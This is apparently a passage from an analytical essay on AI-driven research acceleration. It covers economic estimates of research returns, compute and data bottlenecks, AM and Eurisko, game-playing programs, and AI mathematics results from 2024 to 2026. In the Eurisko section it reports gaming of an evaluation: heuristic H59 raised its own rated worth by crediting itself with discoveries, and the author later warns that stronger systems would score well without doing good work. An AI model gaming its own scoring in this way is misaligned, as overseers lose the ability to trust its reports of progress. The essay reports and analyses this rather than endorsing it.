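Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and it is less than 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's results. Under full automation E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, which is again the condition that r, defined as λ/β, exceeds 1. The table above covers the case λ = 1.

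In the simplest version of this model, the researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, says this is really a model of a labour explosion and treats it as something like a lower bound, since the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They studied computer vision, language models, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each subfield, and measured results using earlier estimates of how quickly the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had fallen.

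The central estimates of r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Chan and colleagues used these numbers to calculate how much progress would speed up. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times as fast after between eight and nine doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the current pace, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. After that, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

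One input to this calculation, a λ of 1.40, is implausible. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6, although researchers working at the same time normally get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either exponent alone. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, Chan and colleagues' method gives about 23 months instead of 17. So the result doesn't depend much on the odd value of λ, but it does depend on r staying above 1.

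Ho and Whitfill acknowledge weaknesses in their data. Their count of papers on language misses ideas that came from other areas. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique heavily inspired by work on computer vision. Their data on results gave only an average growth rate for each subfield, so they had to assume that progress had been steady.

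They also tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's spending and staff after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The company's compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, these figures give an r of about 0.96.

Other estimates also fall close to 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently models run, whereas earlier estimates measured how efficiently companies could train them. Tadepalli's estimate, based mainly on the computing needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Ege Erdil and colleagues published an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess in 2024. Chess programs have ratings that go back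 many years, so the data on results are much better than for other kinds of AI, but chess is a poor guide to AI research as a whole.

All these numbers come from a period when companies were adding chips very quickly, which probably makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed supply. Some improvements, such as the transformer, bring big gains only when there is a lot of compute, so part of what looks like progress in software may come from hardware. Most estimates also err in the other direction by leaving out improvements made after a model's main training run, such as better ways of connecting it to tools.

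The model may also fail when growth is very fast. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers many times over in a few years. Taken literally, the equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill argue that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

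### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so an automated workforce would need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If research requires thought and experiments in fixed proportions, adding a million researchers without adding chips for experiments would not speed up progress.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out how far researchers' labor can replace compute in AI research. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to salaries. They used each company's response to estimate the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it is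 below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort however many researchers there are.

Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite results. When compute was measured directly, its elasticity of substitution with researchers was 2.58, so the companies seemed able to substitute one for the other quite easily. The second measure was the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its latest models. Those models were growing so quickly that the price of each such experiment rose faster than salaries. With this measure, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers have to be used in fixed proportions.

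Whether compute is a bottleneck therefore depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. Chan and colleagues consider this unsettled. Researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models, but they can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and a bigger workforce might find better ways to do so.

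Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question, because they had only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. An incorrect ratio would cancel out of the comparison if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if the true ratio changed much over the decade, Whitfill and Wu's second estimate could be badly wrong.

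Whether compute becomes a bottleneck depends partly on how large experiments must be. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many automated researchers. If experiments can stay the same size, the company may also be able to run twice as many of them on the same chips, so neither input would limit the other. But if researchers must test their ideas on something close to the latest model, the efficiency gain doesn't allow more experiments, because it also makes the latest model more powerful, and an experiment that keeps up with that model uses as many chips as before.

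Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, in which scarce compute slows research but doesn't stop it. If a 1% increase in compute adds about two-thirds of a per cent to research effort, a 1% increase in labour adds the remaining third. When only labour grows, the effective value of r is therefore a third of the original estimate. Their range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to roughly 0.4 to 0.6, and the feedback loop fades. The two-thirds figure comes from compute's share of OpenAI's research budget, so this is a serious correction, and Chan and colleagues' figure of a year and a half doesn't include it.

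Even a strict ceiling on the speed of software progress could leave room for a lot of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example in which compute and labour are fairly hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of about 0.83. Unlimited superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast as today. (If both inputs have equal weight, the exact ceiling is 2^5, or 32.) At that speed, two and a half years of progress at today's pace would take a month. Progress would later slow because ideas would get harder to find while the ceiling stayed fixed, but the fast period could last long enough to count as an intelligence explosion.

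Compute could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the compute used for training. Better algorithms raise capability until A reaches T, after which capability stays at T² until T increases. Real algorithms don't have such a strict limit, but one study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithmic progress to date had mostly favoured large models over small ones.

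### Data and the length of each round

More researchers are also of limited use if the models lack data to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers have reduced the need for such text by rewarding models for answers that can be verified. Something similar is possible in AI research, since an agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether it got faster. It is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive experiment. So a lack of data may limit the feedback loop itself less than it limits what the resulting machines can do in other fields.

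The remaining obstacle is time. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, and the next round depends on its result. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model after its main training instead of starting again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* also points out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so each round might be quicker than the last. But if training becomes twice as efficient, a company can get either the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, not both.

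Progress comes in steps. A company finishes a better system, then puts it to work producing the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that it is crucial. The equations above instead treat improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in efficiency immediately enlarged the workforce.

If the generation time is fixed, growth cannot reach infinity in finite time. If each generation takes three months, for example, only forty fit into ten years, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite, though it may be enormous. The same is true if the generation time shrinks towards some minimum above zero. Ord proves that a singularity requires the lengths of all the generations to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up to more than any limit.

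The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. Suppose machines design faster chips, and each new generation doubles the machines' speed. If the first round takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. But if the rounds shrink more slowly, taking one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, their total length grows without limit and there is no singularity, however large the gain from each round.

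Nobody expects the generation time of real AI research to reach zero. Ord notes that improvement loops take from seconds, for an agent rewriting the tools and instructions around a model, to decades, for a new way of manufacturing chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate while machines replaced people and the loops got shorter, then settle into steady exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off.

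This rules out a vertical growth curve but not an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that if machines made AI research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

His analysis also makes it harder to recognise a singularity in advance. Suppose that some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and this is finite at every date. In the simple economic model, however, rising growth rates like these lead to a singularity. Measurements over a short period aren't enough to tell which kind of growth is happening.

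### Chips and money

Assuming a fixed supply of chips is a simplification. Automated researchers could design better chips, and companies could use the revenue from better AI to buy more of them. Either would ease the compute bottleneck, but slowly, because chip factories take years to build.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. Progress in one sector helps the others, and higher economic output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop would be. In a simulation based on recent trends, fully automating software research and 5% of research in the other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Ord's objection applies here too, since the last stages would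 require new chips faster than anyone could make them.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, subjective odds that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These odds suggest a trade-off, since the software loop is the fastest but also the most likely to fade.

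### The gap between a mathematician and an automated laboratory

All the calculations of r above start after machines have taken over AI research. Whitfill and Wu assume a system that can fully replace a human AI researcher. Chan and colleagues assume full automation when they set research labour proportional to software quality. A human-level creative AI mathematician would not satisfy these assumptions, because AI research also involves writing and debugging large programs, preparing data, running experiments on thousands of chips and deciding what the results mean. Twenty million such mathematicians could do the mathematical part almost at once, but the rest would still take as long as before.

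Tadepalli's model drops the assumption of full automation. People always keep some tasks, but their share shrinks as AI improves. An explosion then requires two rates to exceed 1. One is r, measured by how much it costs to run models, and the other measures how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. The slower of the two sets the long-run pace, so machines getting much faster at the tasks they can already do doesn't make up for being slow to take over new ones.

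Tadepalli estimates the second rate from the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023 on software and research tasks tested by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths that each doubling lets machines take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting estimate of the second rate is 3.45, which is above 1, but the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Both rates exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are noisy and describe past rather than current AI development. The model also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments and training.

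The second rate is high because AI has been improving at many kinds of software and research work at once. A machine that improved only at mathematics would take over the mathematical tasks but no others. Its second rate would then fall to zero, and Tadepalli's model would predict no explosion, even if the machine were better than every human mathematician.

Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They measure AI with an index that combines the results of many tests. On their assumptions, acceleration sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They make a rough estimate of the actual effect by taking at face value a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained about 16 points since early 2025, so a fourfold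 increase works out to about 9% per point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is too high, so the true effect was probably smaller. But they expect the effect to grow as models improve, and Chan and colleagues judge that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold.

The same economists distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. They think an acceleration could begin in tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as optimising algorithms, programming and much of mathematics. If machines excel at mathematics because its answers are easy to check, that is some evidence that they will soon excel at the checkable parts of AI research, even if neither skill helps with the other.

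But some of the easily checked work has limited room for improvement. If the code that runs a model already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Large gains may have to come from new model designs, which are expensive to test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think AI progress may come in spurts that end when the easy work is done. A wider acceleration would require machines to improve the difficult parts too, or to find something during a spurt that removes the limit, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

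## Earlier machines that reached or passed human level: AM, Eurisko, chess and Go

A machine mathematician would first have to reach the point where the economic models start. Two of the five premises matter most at that stage, namely that the machine's ability extends well past human level and that it transfers from mathematics to AI research. Both premises can be compared with the record of earlier machines, since programmers have built several since the 1970s that did inventive or champion-level work in a single field.

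### How AM rediscovered arithmetic

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built a program called AM to imitate the way mathematicians invent concepts and guess how they are related before proving anything. He gave it 115 simple concepts about sets, such as equality and deletion, and no information about numbers or proofs (Lenat 1976, *AM*).

AM stored each concept as a record with about 25 slots, such as its definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Most slots started empty, and AM filled them by following about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb. Some heuristics proposed tasks, some altered a concept to make a new one, and some estimated how interesting a concept was. AM kept the proposed tasks on a list called the agenda, along with the reasons for doing each task and a priority based on those reasons. It repeatedly carried out the task with the highest priority and added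 any new tasks that resulted.

Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM at MIT, traced some of its discoveries in *Discovery Systems* (1987). Together with Lenat's thesis, his account gives this route from sets to prime numbers:

1. AM looked for pairs of collections that were equal and found very few.
2. One heuristic recommends weakening any test that almost everything fails. AM weakened equality into a test of whether two collections are the same size.
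3. A rule called Canonize looked for a standard form that would make collections of the same size equal. It replaced every member with the symbol T, so any collection of three things became T, T, T.
4. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers". AM restricted its existing operations to them, which gave it addition and multiplication.
5. Another heuristic recommends studying the inverse of an interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication gives the factors of a number.
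6. Another recommends looking at extreme cases. The numbers with the fewest factors are the primes.

AM went on to conjecture that every number breaks down into primes in only one way, and it also proposed Goldbach's conjecture, about writing even numbers as sums of primes. It discovered several ideas that were new to Lenat, but no new mathematics entirely by itself. When Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive there, so its heuristics carried over to a neighbouring part of mathematics.

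AM worked only on choosing what to study and inventing concepts, the two parts of mathematical research that a computer can't check, and never attempted a proof.

It is hard to say how much of this AM did unaided. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in a paper also called *AM*, used it as a case study of impressive programs whose ideas nobody has clearly stated, and they found its techniques "somewhat obscure". In the paper's opening, reprinted in Partridge (1990), they complain that in some AI research the written theory doesn't match the program in detail, and that the writer plays this down or even hides it. Lenat accepted much of the criticism. In the code he had often merged several of the published rules into one large block, so AM had about 150 rules, some of them very big, rather than the 243 he had listed. A big rule can hold a lot of the programmer's own knowledge of mathematics. Haase makes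 the related point that in step 4 AM had only produced rows of identical symbols, and it was Lenat who connected them with the idea of number.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies to find out why it worked and why it stopped working. That is a little harsh on Lenat, who spent years trying to explain both. Haase thought this made Lenat unusual in a field where researchers normally dropped a program after a handful of examples.

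### Why AM stalled

Lenat himself argued in *EURISKO* (1983) that AM had been lucky in its subject. It stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. The program for "set of sets", for example, checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" defined another sensible concept. Many useful ideas in elementary mathematics take only a line or two of Lisp, so small changes to one often produced another. But as AM built concepts out of earlier concepts, the definitions grew to half a page, and the same small changes seldom produced anything useful. AM needed new heuristics to suit its new concepts and had no way of inventing them.

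Haase found another reason why AM stalled. AM used its Canonize rule once, to get from collections to numbers, and could never have used it again. The rule recognised only a few simple kinds of likeness between lists, and AM's numbers were rows of identical Ts, with no structure left for the rule to work on. Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its results as material for further discoveries. An intelligence explosion has the same requirement, which AM stopped meeting after a few rounds.

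### Eurisko and its heuristics

Lenat's remedy was Eurisko, an early attempt at recursive self-improvement. In Eurisko every heuristic was a concept, so the heuristics that altered mathematical concepts could also alter heuristics.

At first the altered heuristics were almost all useless. Each consisted of two big blocks of Lisp, some more than a page long, and a small change to a block that size usually broke it. Over six years Lenat divided the blocks into many specialised slots, until the average piece of code had shrunk from 60 lines to three, after which changes began to produce useful heuristics. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown admit that they had badly underestimated how hard it would be for a program to learn new heuristics, and say that how a program represents its ideas is crucial to what it can discover. Lenat also wrote that "heuristics are like most other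 domains, it's mathematics that's special". If so, AM's success with numbers was poor evidence that the same method would work in other domains, or on AM itself.

Eurisko's most famous success was in a science-fiction war game called Traveller. Players design a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the game, and Eurisko then simulated battles between fleets. After each battle it compared the two designs, wrote several design rules that would have favoured the winner, tested these on earlier battles, and used the ones that held up to design new fleets. This took 1,300 hours of computing.

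Most of the human players brought about 20 large ships with thin armour and one enormous gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with a great many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five, leaving 81 against 15. Eurisko's fleet destroyed the remaining 15 in four more exchanges. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

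Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%. Every morning he had gone through the night's results, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding those he liked. He told the writer George Johnson that he had never played Traveller by hand, so his contribution was not expertise at the game. He thought Eurisko had mostly found loopholes. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko put 101 people on ships that needed 99. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

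Lenat tried Eurisko in eight fields, and in most of them someone had to enter the basic concepts by hand. By his own account it did best in Traveller and in the design of three-dimensional computer chips, where it found a simple device that calculates two logical functions at once. In mathematics it repeated much of what AM had done, and after about 500 hours it had still found no powerful heuristics specific to sets or numbers. Lenat suggested that so many great minds had already worked on elementary mathematics that little was left to find by such simple means.

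That may be right, but Eurisko was also much better placed to learn in Traveller, because a simulated battle had a winner unless it ended in a draw. In mathematics it had only its own ratings of how much each concept or heuristic was worth, and these could go badly wrong. One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, rose to a worth of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited until he worked out that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated conjecture appeared. Any safeguard would have been part of the code that the heuristics could change, so he eventually moved some of the program into a protected area.

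Eurisko never improved itself quickly. Its changes to the code that controlled it always caused bugs. When it replaced one of Lisp's equality tests with a faster, stricter one throughout its own code, most of the replacements were mistakes, though a few saved time. Its most helpful change was the division of its heuristics into small slots, which was mainly Lenat's work, although Eurisko later added some slots. This fits Klainerman's view that people supply the new frameworks. In 1987 Haase wrote that AM had made super-intelligent machines seem imminent, but that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

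### How long machines took to cross the human range

Games show more clearly how fast machines improve, because matches have results and players have ratings. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, and that one would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late. As TechTalks' *All the important games artificial intelligence has conquered* (2018) recounts, IBM's Deep Blue lost to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and beat him in a six-game rematch the next year. Deep Blue used brute force to test huge numbers of possible moves with rules that people had written.

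AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years to get from a human beginner's level to superhuman play. That period must have ended some years after Deep Blue's victory in 1997, because no computer was playing chess 49 years earlier, in 1948. The group made similar estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). AI Impacts (2020) also covered StarCraft, a computer strategy game, and ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs.

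| Task | Time to cross the human range | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| English draughts | 33 to 38 years from beginner to superhuman, ending in 1994 | perfect play after another 13 years |
| Chess | about 49 years from beginner to superhuman | about 11 more years to the highest level known in 2020 |
| Go | more than 30 years from beginner to superhuman, ending in 2017 | further gains up to 2020 |
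| StarCraft | about 20 years from beginner to high professional | no estimate |
| ImageNet | 3 years from an untrained person's level to a trained person's | no estimate |

Human chess ratings run from about 800 to 2,882, and machines took 49 years to cross that range, gaining a little over 40 points a year on average. These figures count against the idea that a machine must cross the human range quickly because the village idiot and Einstein are close together on Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence.

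Five tasks are too few for a general rule, especially when four of them are games. The list also favours tasks that machines eventually mastered, since nobody can time a crossing that hasn't finished. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, another attempt to collect such times, was limited because researchers had tested some programs only against experts, leaving no record of when those programs passed ordinary people. Computers became vastly more powerful over these decades, so the times depend on hardware as well as on the difficulty of the task.

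However, a machine that matches the best mathematicians has already crossed the human range, so the right-hand column of the table matters more for the extension premise. The level of the best human players did not limit the programs for any of the three board games. They all kept improving after they passed the champions, and draughts programs stopped only because they had reached perfect play.

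The change was fastest in Go, where programs took three decades to reach the top of the human range and then 19 months to far surpass it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which had beaten the version that played Lee by 100 games to none.

But people, not AlphaGo, designed AlphaGo Zero, and they could have done so just as well if AlphaGo had been a slightly weaker player. The jump came from a better training method, which happened to arrive around the time machines reached champion level. So Go supports the claim that machines can go from human level to far beyond it very quickly, but not Good's explanation that they do so because they take over their own design.

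### What self-play supplied

AlphaGo first learned by imitating games between people. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against themselves. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI super-intelligent to play Go, and math?*, points out that this freed AlphaZero from the limits of imitation, so it could try strategies that no person had used. It played tens of millions of games. The best human players have since learned new moves from Go programs.

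Self-play gave AlphaZero an exact score, because the rules of Go determine who has won. It also gave the program as much practice as DeepMind was willing to pay for, against an opponent that was always exactly as good as itself. Each improvement made the opponent stronger too, which made the next games better to learn from. This is a real feedback loop, but it improved only the program's play. The learning algorithm, network design and chips stayed as people had made them. Eurisko's simulated battles were a crude version of this loop, and they too produced a champion at one game.

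DeepMind used the same method, AlphaZero, for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and it beat the leading program in each. But the engineers trained a separate network for each game, and the network that had mastered Go could not play chess. If only the method transfers in mathematics too, AI companies could use what they learned from building a superhuman machine mathematician to build other superhuman machines, wherever attempts can be scored exactly and repeated many times, but the mathematician itself would not be much use at other work. Game programs may be a misleading guide, because today's leading mathematical systems are language models that can also write code and discuss experiments. Their skills are far more likely to overlap than those of two networks trained on different board games.

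### From games to mathematics

The Fields medalist Richard Borcherds and others compare mathematics with chess, and the comparison is fairly close for finding proofs. Varoquaux thought in early 2025 that mathematics might be the next field in which AI became superhuman, since a verified proof can serve as a reward, as a win does in Go. He didn't expect this to lead to general superintelligence, because few other activities are so easy to score.

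Practice is harder to arrange in mathematics than in Go. A Go program can get a suitable opponent by playing against itself, but a mathematician needs statements to prove that are neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. A proof checker doesn't help choose them. It accepts a correct proof that 48,371 + 9,206 = 57,577 just as it would accept a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so a machine rewarded only for correct proofs could go on producing sums like that forever.

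There is also no agreed way to score the value of a concept. AM used estimates of interest that Lenat had written into its heuristics. *Automatic Concept Formation in Pure Mathematics* (Colton, 1999) describes a later program, HR, which invented concepts and conjectures and passed the conjectures to other programs that tried to prove or refute them. HR then used the results, along with estimates like AM's, to judge which concepts were interesting. It found some new mathematics this way. Although the proofs were certain, the measure of interest was still its designers' opinion of what mathematicians would like.

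An opinion of that kind may be good enough to guide a weak program. A stronger one would find more ways to score well without doing good mathematics, much as H59 exploited the scoring within Eurisko and Eurisko exploited the rules on ships' crews. The lesson of Go therefore applies best to proofs and counterexamples, where a machine at the level of the best people could plausibly be far ahead of them within a year or two. The only reliable test of a new theory is whether other mathematicians take it up, which can take decades, whereas AlphaZero needed to learn from the results of tens of millions of games.

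## What AI did in mathematics from 2024 to 2026

Board-game programs kept improving after they passed the best human players. Since 2024, mathematics has been a more relevant test of the extension premise. In July 2024, the best AI systems solved four of the six problems in a contest for school students. In November 2026, one of their successors proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with a mathematician. The results in between show how quickly AI moved through the range of human ability, how much people helped, and which parts of mathematical research people still did themselves.

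### From contests to research problems

The Indian Express' *When machines do math* reports AI scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the maximum is 42. In 2024 two specialised programs from Google DeepMind scored 28, enough for a silver medal. In 2025 models from Google and OpenAI each scored 35, enough for gold. In 2026 several models scored 42. After that the Olympiad could no longer measure progress by the best models, because even a machine far better than any student can't score above 42.

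In early 2025, Terence Tao and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 math problems. AlphaEvolve is a DeepMind system that writes programs, tests them and modifies the best ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it slightly improved on the best known answer to 23 of the problems, equalled it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. One of the mathematicians estimated that an expert might have needed a few months to get any one of these results, which took AlphaEvolve a day or two. But AlphaEvolve could only search for mathematical objects that scored well on a measure the mathematicians had given it.

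Language models could attempt proofs, but they needed close supervision. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of UCLA used ChatGPT to settle a question from 1983 about whether a well-known optimisation method always converges on an answer. The model kept producing incorrect proofs with some correct steps. Ryu checked each one, kept the correct steps and fed them back to ChatGPT. He proved a simplified version in about 12 hours and the full version after a few more days.

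In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt still put AI models at "about the level of a contest problem" (Alberto, *The Month AI Conquered Math*, 2026). The next month, eleven mathematicians set a test called First Proof. One of them, Mohammed Abouzaid, complained that technology companies favour results they can measure automatically. The organisers chose ten problems they had recently solved but not published, so no model could have seen the answers, and they kept their solutions encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems (Harvard Gazette, *When you do the math, humans still rule*, 2026). Quanta Magazine reports that AI systems solved more than half, but with varying amounts of human help and no formal marking.

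Experts marked a second round. None of the four systems that took part, including ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, matched a top mathematician, according to Gulf News' *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won*. The results, released on 10 June 2026, covered only these systems, and an unreleased OpenAI model had done something much harder three weeks earlier.

### May to August 2026

The best detailed account of what a public model could do that spring is *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026), by the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers. He gave the model some open questions about how many different totals you can get by adding h numbers, with repeats allowed, from a set of k whole numbers. Only some counts are possible. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had shown how to construct sets that achieve them, but his sets contained numbers that grow exponentially with k. The question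 was whether much smaller numbers would work.

Rajagopal's sets included powers of 4, such as 1, 4, 16 and 64. Each is four times the one before, which makes some of the sums coincide in a controlled way. Rajagopal asked ChatGPT, through Gowers, whether smaller numbers could have the same effect. ChatGPT replaced the powers with separate pairs, each consisting of a moderately sized number and four times that number. It chose the first numbers in the pairs so that their sums never coincide by accident. The new set has about half as many pairs in which one number is four times the other as the powers do, which is enough for the rest of Rajagopal's proof to work almost unchanged.

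As far as Rajagopal could tell, the idea was completely original. He said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two, and ChatGPT took less than an hour. The whole result took just under two hours, including the writing up, and Gowers judged it to be a reasonable chapter of a PhD thesis. Gowers put his own mathematical input at zero, but Rajagopal had built the framework and asked the question that the new idea answers.

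On 20 May OpenAI announced its counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The model used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Gowers wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Four mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove the real-number version of another Paul Erdős conjecture, about sums and products.

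In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks a specialist in algebraic number theory would probably have found a counterexample by looking for one, but that none had reason to because most people believed the conjecture. If so, the model's success came from combining knowledge of several fields, not from a deeper idea than a person could have.

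In the summer, Levent Alpöge and Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about polynomials. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made progress for at least a decade. One gave the first example of a group (an algebraic structure that describes symmetries) that finite rearrangements cannot approximate. Another showed that the multicolour Ramsey number grows faster than exponentially, which Gowers had not necessarily expected anyone to prove in his lifetime. OpenAI said the computing for each solution cost less than $2,000. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that the company had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

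### September to November 2026

The Navier–Stokes result in September cost far more and relied heavily on human ideas. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had pioneered a way to make a mathematical fluid break down. Their method adds small, rapid ripples to a flow, and the slower motion amplifies each ripple until it dominates the flow and can amplify the next, finer one. The method needed an outside force, which wasn't perfectly smooth in earlier work on similar equations. Tao (2026) explains that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant input from AI, made the method work with a smooth force for several equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

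OpenAI then solved the forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which includes friction. The company reportedly used 10,000 agents on it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, puts the computing cost at about $15 million or more, at least 7,500 times the limit OpenAI gave for each August problem. Aaronson writes that OpenAI had heard of Alpöge and Buckmaster's progress and began working on it with much greater resources. The two sides dispute what happened, but they agree that all of the work depends on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach.

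In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, counts 377 and says most came from a single prompt. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* gives the number as 706, so the two may be counting different things.

On 20 November Alpöge and his colleagues announced three results. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao ranks them from best to least understood. A readable, computer-checked paper showed that the Euler equations can break down with no outside force. A second paper, readable but still incomplete, extended this to the Navier–Stokes equations. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last because it existed only as 17 million lines of Lean.

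The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the Riemann proof as correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted it (Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026)). VentureBeat reports that the work took roughly six weeks, though Torres describes months of repeated, expert-guided effort.

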